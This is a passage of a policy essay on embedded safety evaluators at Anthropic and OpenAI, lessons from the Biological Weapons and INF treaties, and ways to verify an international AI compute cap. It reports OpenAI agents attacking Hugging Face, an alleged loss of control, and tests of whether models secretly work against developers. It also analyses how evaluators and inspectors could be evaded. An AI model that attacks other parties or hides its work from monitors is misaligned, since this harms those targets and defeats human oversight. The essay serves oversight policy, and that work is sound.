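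The table compares three of the agreements. Its entry on METR's funding relies on *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), which reported that Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Level of risk, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
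| **Duration** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and records |
| **Limits** | No customer data or legally privileged material, and usually no model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
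| **Funding** | Probably METR's own | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI covers computing power and equipment |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| **Redaction** | Narrow categories only; METR may object publicly | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

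OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will choose its own priorities within that run. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of that monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI admits that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

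Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

Anthropic's terms for METR are also unusual among its own agreements. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Only the highest tier offers access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's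 August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish, more than they ended up with, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about limits on access.

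In an earlier pilot with a four-week assessment window, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot, in which METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they work through a problem. Such access is more informative than a signature. However, there is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI has since admitted an embedded team on terms like those METR has at Anthropic. For xAI, the public evidence is Musk's post and the Accord.

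### Measuring the terms against a standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its agreements. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five minimum conditions for a credible assessment:

- The evaluator is independent of the company. It has full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on its findings.
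- The company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- The evaluator can publish its methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as security or privacy.
- The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding is safe if it reaches them.
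- The evaluator has the access of a highly privileged employee and can talk to relevant staff candidly and in private.

Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff at METR and SecureBio, had an interest in these demands because their organizations want more access to AI companies. But the conditions are reasonable for anyone who wants to rely on the results. Transluce soon accepted much less than the signatories had demanded, and acknowledges that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's.

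METR's position at Anthropic comes fairly close to this standard on access and publication. However, Anthropic excludes model architecture, which the letter's exception for data from customers and other third parties doesn't cover. OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations working on different problems, but clearly falls short on access. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

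Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that seeing how staff discuss their work with each other helps outsiders notice what they have missed. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he too concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had tied the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge, and Mowshowitz thought the programme might well satisfy the Accord.

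OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company has a procedure for confirming information they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

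This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. But Altman promised more than a pilot in September, so a rival that relied on his promise would have expected more than it got in November. That rival now has to decide whether OpenAI is slowly fulfilling the promise or backing out of it.

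OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety made this harder to judge. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced its agreements, he wrote that Altman's phrase had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI defended its programme as a first stage that it would build on. Boise State Public Radio's report includes this defence but no explanation from the company for the dismissals.

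The dismissals therefore do not prove that OpenAI punished anyone for supporting outside scrutiny, but they could still weaken the evaluations. Employees who know about a problem may be afraid to tell an assessor after seeing colleagues who worked on safety leave, whatever the reason.

### What a cheating company could hide

A signal is informative only if it burdens an exploitative developer more than a trustworthy one, so these agreements should be judged by how much harder they make it to cheat. A company that had promised to slow down but was secretly training a more capable model would have to hide the computing power it used, the work of the people involved and the model's test results. If it was skimping on safety, it would have to hide incidents, warnings from staff, and signs that its training had rewarded bad behaviour.

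Hiding a secret project from METR would be difficult at Anthropic. METR sees about as much as the company's own risk assessors, so the project would usually have to be hidden from them too. Anthropic could in principle confine incriminating discussions to its lawyers, or greatly improve a model's architecture without telling METR. But METR might still notice the effects, and everyone who knew would have to avoid telling a team that works in the same building.

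OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators leave more unchecked. METR's alignment assessment covers the largest reinforcement learning run, so it could miss a smaller run that is equally dangerous. Apollo works on models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI in advance. If Transluce discovered something alarming in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report. But it could not publish the result, so rivals would learn nothing about the kind of model that worries them most. The assessments also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so a company could pass all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

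The earlier signalling example shows how much evaluators' access matters. A useful signal had to cost a trustworthy developer less than 2 and an exploitative one more than 3. Suppose that admitting evaluators costs any developer 1 in leaks and staff time, and that an exploitative developer would lose another 5 if exposed. The signal then works only if evaluators would catch more than 40% of exploitative developers. If they can look everywhere and notice 80% of violations, an exploitative developer expects to lose 5 and refuses to let them in. If they can look in only one of four places where a violation might be, they catch 20%. An exploitative developer then expects to lose 2, which is less than the 3 it gains from being trusted, so it lets them in just as a trustworthy one would.

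Even this is too generous if the company knows beforehand where the evaluators will look, because it can then put the violation somewhere else and lose only 1. A narrow assessment would deter cheating better if the evaluators chose which runs to examine after the work was done. METR's freedom to set priorities within a single run at OpenAI is a small step in this direction.

Restrictions are less harmful if evaluators can reveal them. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. If a trustworthy developer would refuse one request in five for good security reasons and an exploitative one would refuse three in five, a single refusal should lower a rival's confidence that the developer is trustworthy from 50% to 25%. A company that wants others to trust it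 would have to refuse rarely, because it could no longer rely on evaluators to stay silent about refusals.

Evaluators can also miss problems when they have access to the evidence. Two METR researchers and one from another organisation investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Longer stays should help, but the science of testing models is also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. If evaluators report no problems, the company may therefore have behaved well, or there may be problems that nobody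 yet knows how to find.

Another weakness is delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it lengthens the detection lag for rivals. Apollo's assessment will take four months, which is between a third and two thirds of the period in which Amodei feared that a misaligned swarm could become far more destructive. A company that wanted to reassure its competitors would need to let evaluators report a serious breach at once and leave the details for later.

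The ban on publishing results about internal models has the one advantage of keeping close rivals from learning how close they are. OpenAI could get the same protection by letting Transluce publish only whether an internal model had met an agreed safety rule.

METR's presence at both companies might eventually make such statements easier to believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen to let METR in, so neither could easily dismiss its findings about the other. But METR is currently doing different work at each company, and a favourable report on one OpenAI training run would not be comparable with a review of Anthropic's practices as a whole.

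### Why critics doubt the companies' motives

Companies still choose who examines them. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if it is unpaid. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it wants the deeper access that OpenAI may grant in 2027. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

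Commercial ties worsen the conflict. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. That partnership does not fit the Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar doubt. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. But according to the same report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good on its own.

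Mother Jones objects that OpenAI and its assessors call their work "collaborations", and that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Its objection about OpenAI's control nevertheless rests on terms that the assessors themselves have published.

OpenAI also had reasons to admit evaluators that had little to do with reassuring rivals. Its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Under that pressure, a careless company would want respected outsiders in its offices as much as a careful one would, so the decision to invite them is weak evidence of how careful OpenAI is, and the terms it grants them are better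 evidence.

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means using rules to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. His case for pacing gives the charge of capture some support, because he says that coordination would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on the pace of development that applied to everyone might therefore protect the position of whoever was ahead when it began. The limit could still be a good idea, since companies in an assurance game will hold back only if doing so does not ruin them. But a rival that was behind could reasonably ask whether the limit would improve safety or just keep it behind.

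### The legal obstacle to agreeing on a pace

Even if the companies trusted each other's motives, they might still be unable to make an agreement. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay products or limit improvements could look like a cartel. Good intentions may not make such a promise legal. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

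Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. This is a particular problem in an assurance game, where the players need to tell each other what they will do. A company can decide by itself to slow down or to admit evaluators, but if it first asks its competitors for assurance that they will slow down too, it comes closer to the kind of agreement the law may forbid. A company may therefore be legally safest when it holds back alone, even though it then has the most to lose.

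Legislation would remove much of this problem, because companies would obey a common rule instead of having to negotiate one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: requirements to assess risk, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. A law could also give evaluators a right to access, so they would not have to bargain for it with the company they were assessing.

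Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. The access it has given METR is one of them. He expects such steps to spread through what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. Amodei asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

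Reputation could plausibly spread embedded evaluation in this way, and OpenAI did match Anthropic's pledge on the day it appeared. But recruits and customers can more easily see that a company has evaluators than what it allows them to do, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement more fully than it matched the access for evaluators. The same pressure would probably be weaker for limits on speed, since many customers and investors want the most capable model as soon as possible.

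Amodei also concedes that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Competitors cannot plan around that promise, because only Anthropic can report what it believes.

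## Two arms control treaties, one without inspection and one with it

A law like the one Amodei proposed could force companies in one country to admit evaluators, but no court can make a rival state do the same, so states have to agree to let each other's inspectors in. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germs and toxins prepared for use as weapons against people, animals or crops, but it set up no inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and each side posted inspectors outside one of the other's factories.

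### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 the United States announced that it would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and by mid-1971 it had destroyed its stocks. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty that would have banned research on such weapons and allowed on-site checks. According to slides from CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre, on a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text together and removed the research ban and the on-site checks. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

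The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, and its leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The new work used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to vaccines and antibiotics. Much of it took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that did some civilian research as a cover. *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek's memoir of helping to run Biopreparat, describes a network of more than forty sites.

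Most employees officially knew only a cover story. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and many of its staff heard that it worked on defence against biological attack. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at the Vector institute had clearance to know that the work was for weapons, although one senior scientist thought the others had probably guessed.

### What each side believed

The United States had stopped before there was a treaty, so its restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint. American and British intelligence suspected a Soviet programme but greatly underestimated it.

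What Soviet leaders believed is harder to establish. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them the United States was breaking it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, repeated this in briefings without offering evidence. If the leaders believed it too, they were acting partly out of fear. But they may have seen a chance to gain an advantage now that the Americans had stopped. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, described the policy as cynical deception. The scientists who proposed the expansion in 1971 also wanted money for molecular genetics.

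From about 1965 to mid-1971, the United States used double agents to mislead the Soviet Union about its biological weapons. After 1969, the agents spread the story that a secret American programme continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that this may have reinforced what Soviet leaders already suspected. However, the Soviet leadership's available papers show no trace of the deception, and none of the historians' informants had heard of it. The United States had also invited senior Soviet officials to see its former weapons laboratory, but they dismissed the offer. So even a state that had disarmed and was willing to show it could not be sure its rival would believe it.

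### How long confirmation took

The first strong clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention by asking. Outsiders could not establish the cause of the outbreak, because anthrax also occurs naturally and the treaty gave them no right to inspect.

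Ten years later, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to the West. He had directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, and he revealed a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990, reluctant to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev said he would look into it, and later said there was no programme. Western experts made their first visits in 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they saw.

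Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation only in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. He also conceded that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, as the Jamestown Foundation reported. The admission came 13 years after the first strong clue and more than two years after the defection of a man who had run part of the programme.

Some of the officials who denied the programme did not know the truth. When Alibek delivered a draft reply to the 1990 protest, the deputy foreign minister said he knew that none of it was true, but his ministry depended on the military for its information. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, then complained that his own deputies were keeping him from finding out what was going on. Foreign governments therefore had to doubt both whether Russia's leaders were honest and whether they controlled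 the laboratories.

### Why nobody could add inspection later

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits. The visits made through 1994 confirmed Western suspicions. Russia had also promised access to military sites, but its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and asked to see American military medical laboratories abroad. The process had ended by 1996. Two decades after Yeltsin's admission, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not say what Russia's three main military laboratories had been doing since 1992.

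The treaty's members tried separately to add inspections that would apply to every member. Under the compromise text of April 2001, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, countries would have declared the facilities they could most easily turn to weapons work, and inspectors would have visited some of them at random. The United States rejected the text that year. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American explanation that the inspections would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons but would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

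Both objections can be right. A vaccine laboratory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, so a brief visit may miss a violation and still expose a company's trade secrets. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the United States mainly wanted to protect its own biodefence work.

Cross (2021) thinks the visits would have been valuable even if they could not prove compliance. One country's secrecy can make another suspect a weapons programme and start its own, and openness would have removed some of that suspicion. But openness would not have stopped a government that wanted the weapons for other reasons.

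### Missiles under inspection

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side first declared how many it had and where they were. The Soviet Union then destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while the other side's inspectors watched. Both countries finished in May 1991, three years after the treaty came into force.

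The American On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counts these visits up to June 1994.

| Type of inspection | What inspectors did | American, at Soviet or ex-Soviet sites | Soviet or Russian, at American sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked the declared numbers | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched the destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped its missile work | 100 | 27 |
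| Short-notice | Returned to formerly declared sites | 105 | 105 |

Up to 30 inspectors from each side also lived permanently outside a missile plant in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They checked vehicles leaving the gates for banned missiles. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, which looked much like the banned SS-20, so American engineers developed a scanner that could tell the two apart without revealing the SS-25's technical details.

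Inspections ended in May 2001. A speech from the US State Department's International Information Programs puts the final count at 851, with 540 by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successors. Disarmament Diplomacy reports 851 by the United States and 540 by Russia, but it seems to give the combined total as the American one. The agency's table supports the speech. It lists 459 American inspections, and the 80 short-notice inspections the treaty allowed each side after the table's date would bring the total to 539.

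### After the inspectors left

After INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, the United States and Russia could still watch each other by satellite. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* notes that American monitoring at Votkinsk also continued under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons. But neither country had a right under the INF Treaty to inspect a suspicious new missile.

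By 2014 the United States was publicly accusing Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. The two sides never resolved the dispute, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

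The treaty therefore worked well while inspections lasted and poorly afterward. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy every missile they had declared. But the inspections were much better suited to confirming that old weapons were gone than to finding new ones, so inspectors might have missed the 9M729 even if they had stayed. Short-notice inspections covered only formerly declared sites, and a cruise missile built at another plant would never have passed through the gate at Votkinsk.

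### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states don't use inspection more often, despite its success in 1988, because inspectors learn too much. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but whatever else they see may help their own country win a war. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

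In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon and the other watches. If the small discount for delay is left aside, the first state keeps its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most a cheating state can lose. G is how much better off a cheating state is with the weapon than if caught without it, and k is the cost of trying.

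Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the other state has to detect at least a third of such efforts. If cheating is faster, with a 20% chance of success per period, it has to detect at least 88%.

That sets a minimum for what inspectors must see. There is also a maximum, because the inspected state will not let inspectors in if they would learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. There are three possible situations.

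| What the watching state needs | Result | Coe and Vaynman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Its own satellites and spies are enough | A deal without inspectors | Limits on large warships in the 1920s; the SALT I missile agreement |
| It needs inspectors, who would reveal little else | A deal with inspectors | The INF Treaty |
| It needs inspectors, who would reveal too much | No deal | Limits on armies and air forces between the world wars; Iraq, 1990–2003 |

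Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that both hid weapons work and ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the inspected side keeps other secrets in the places inspectors want to see.

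The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could then allow as much access as its rival wanted.

### Where the two treaties fit

The missile negotiators moved from the third situation to the second. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to one production plant and used the scanner to protect other designs. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from these inspectors, but both governments thought the plan would reveal enough about cheating without exposing much else that mattered.

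Coe and Vaynman do not apply their theory to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it fits the third situation awkwardly. A month after signing the convention, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, also without inspectors. SALT I worked because it limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, but satellites could not see what was growing in a laboratory. The theory would therefore predict no deal on biological weapons. The two countries did sign a treaty, but they never had a deal in the model's sense, which requires that nobody build the weapon. The Soviet Union was already breaking its promise, and the United States would have kept its own without the treaty.

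### Whether inspection made the difference

The contrast between the two treaties may exaggerate what inspection achieves, because of a selection effect. Suppose that 20 out of 100 pairs of rival states already want to stop an arms race, and only those 20 accept inspectors. All 20 inspected treaties would hold, so inspection would look perfectly effective even though it had changed nobody's behaviour.

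Several writers on arms control suspect something similar. Katzke and Futerman quote Allan Krass, who studied nuclear verification and thought it could do no more than help carry out a political decision to stop. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise holds that both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement matters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more pessimistic. It doubts that hostile states will ever limit weapons they consider critical, and complains that Washington often overlooks violations to protect a treaty. The quiet protests of 1990 partly support this complaint.

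The missile negotiations cannot settle the question, because two things changed between the failed round and the successful one. The Americans offered less intrusive inspections, and Gorbachev came to power. His government was more willing to agree because it had concluded that the Soviet military opposed inspectors largely to hide its disorganisation. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues more generally that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. War on the Rocks points out that states have also reached agreements when relations were tense, so they can want to limit a particular weapon without being friendly.

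A better test is to compare what Gorbachev's government did about missiles and biological weapons in the same years. It gave up 1,846 missiles under inspection while it continued to break the uninspected ban on biological weapons. A general wish to end the arms race was evidently not enough to make it comply with that ban. The comparison is imperfect, since Gorbachev may have cared less about biological weapons or had less control over the people who made them.

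There is one sign that the prospect of inspection changed Soviet behaviour. In November 1986, Soviet leaders began to plan the destruction of their biological stockpiles and weapon-filling machines because they expected a coming treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. But the military obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspection therefore mainly threatened the parts of the programme that inspectors could most easily recognise.

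### Missiles, laboratories and AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how civilian uses of a military technology affect the prospects for controlling it. As Katzke and Futerman explain the argument, inspectors need more access when military and civilian versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Neither problem is serious for missiles, but parts of AI are more like biology, where both problems arise.

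| | Can outsiders count it? | Can they tell a banned use from a permitted one? | How hard is it to replace after destruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes, at known sites | Usually | Needs a missile factory |
| Biological laboratories | The buildings, but not the germs | Often not | A small surviving sample can grow |
| AI computing hardware | Large data centres, yes | Not from outside | Needs advanced chip factories |
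| AI software and model weights | No | Only with close access | Copying a file is enough |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are optimistic about a ban on superintelligence. They expect building superintelligence to require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They suggest keeping these data centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit them without learning about the military systems. They concede that verifying the ban would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

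They may be too confident that such a project would stand out from civilian work. AI companies also use their largest data centres to train commercial models, and satellite images cannot show how capable the next model will be. A ban on all training above a certain size would be easier to check than a rule that allowed training for some purposes. But checking the ban would still require more than counting buildings, and the ban would limit products that companies want to sell.

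The missile scanner is the most useful precedent because it let inspectors check one fact without seeing everything around it. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could similarly report only whether a state had complied. But each side would have to trust that the other could not place spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted similar problems in protecting secrets and in monitoring companies as well as governments. It also warned that states might refuse costly inspections because AI was a low priority for them, though it expected this to change if the dangers became more pressing.

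Time is a greater difficulty. Outsiders needed more than two years to get an admission out of Moscow, even after Pasechnik had told them what to look for. If AI advances as fast as Amodei fears, an equally slow investigation would finish too late. An AI project might also need fewer people than Biopreparat and so have fewer potential defectors.

Inspectors also cannot verify that an AI model has been destroyed as they could with a missile. When a Soviet crew destroyed an SS-20 in front of American inspectors, that missile could not be used again. A developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, and the inspectors could not rule this out even by searching every data centre the developer had declared.

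## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement between states

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are designed to establish that a rival never trained a particular model, because inspectors cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips much as they once counted missiles.

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer got 40% of that in practice, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about 290 days.

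Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through a cap of this kind and assume that the cheater is a state willing to spend billions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, set out four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The work that a state declares really happened as declared.
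- That work obeys the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- The state has no large undeclared stock of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will pick whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three claims but only 20% of violations of the fourth, the agreement as a whole gives them about a 20% chance of catching that state.

### Finding the chips

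Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could watch them all. Each state would also list its existing chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit these sites, check a random sample of chips and install cameras to detect whether anyone moved them later. This requires no new technology, but both governments would have to open their data centres to inspectors.

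Inspectors can check for missing chips using a small random sample. If a state declares a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The registry would reveal where the data centres are, but Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than what runs inside them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

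However, sampling declared chips cannot reveal chips that the state never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret project of 10,000 chips would need only 1% of those.

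Timed signals between a chip and servers around the world might eventually show where the chip is. A state could fake the location if it extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

### Small hidden sites

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The descriptions in this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the training times follow from the assumptions above.

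| H100 chips | What an outsider could see | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

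In one study, an automated test on satellite images found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state making a serious effort could perhaps conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How hard it is to cheat depends heavily on the level of the cap. The proposals reviewed would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A cheater would need a huge site or many years to break a 10²⁷ limit, but a 1,000-chip site that could look like a supermarket from outside could break a 10²⁴ limit in a month.

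A state might also hide its chips underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal an underwater site, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated. It is unclear whether anyone could train a leading model there. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build such sites, so hiring one would create more potential witnesses.

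Splitting the project across several sites has a similar drawback. Developers are getting better at distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, so a state could use ten sites with 1,000 chips each. But if each site has a 10% chance of discovery, inspectors have a 65% chance of finding at least one.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could check all four claims without the other layers.

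| Layer | What it detects | How a state might evade it | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the state declared | Exploiting a flaw or altering the chip's design | Code, data and models | Years away; may need new chips |
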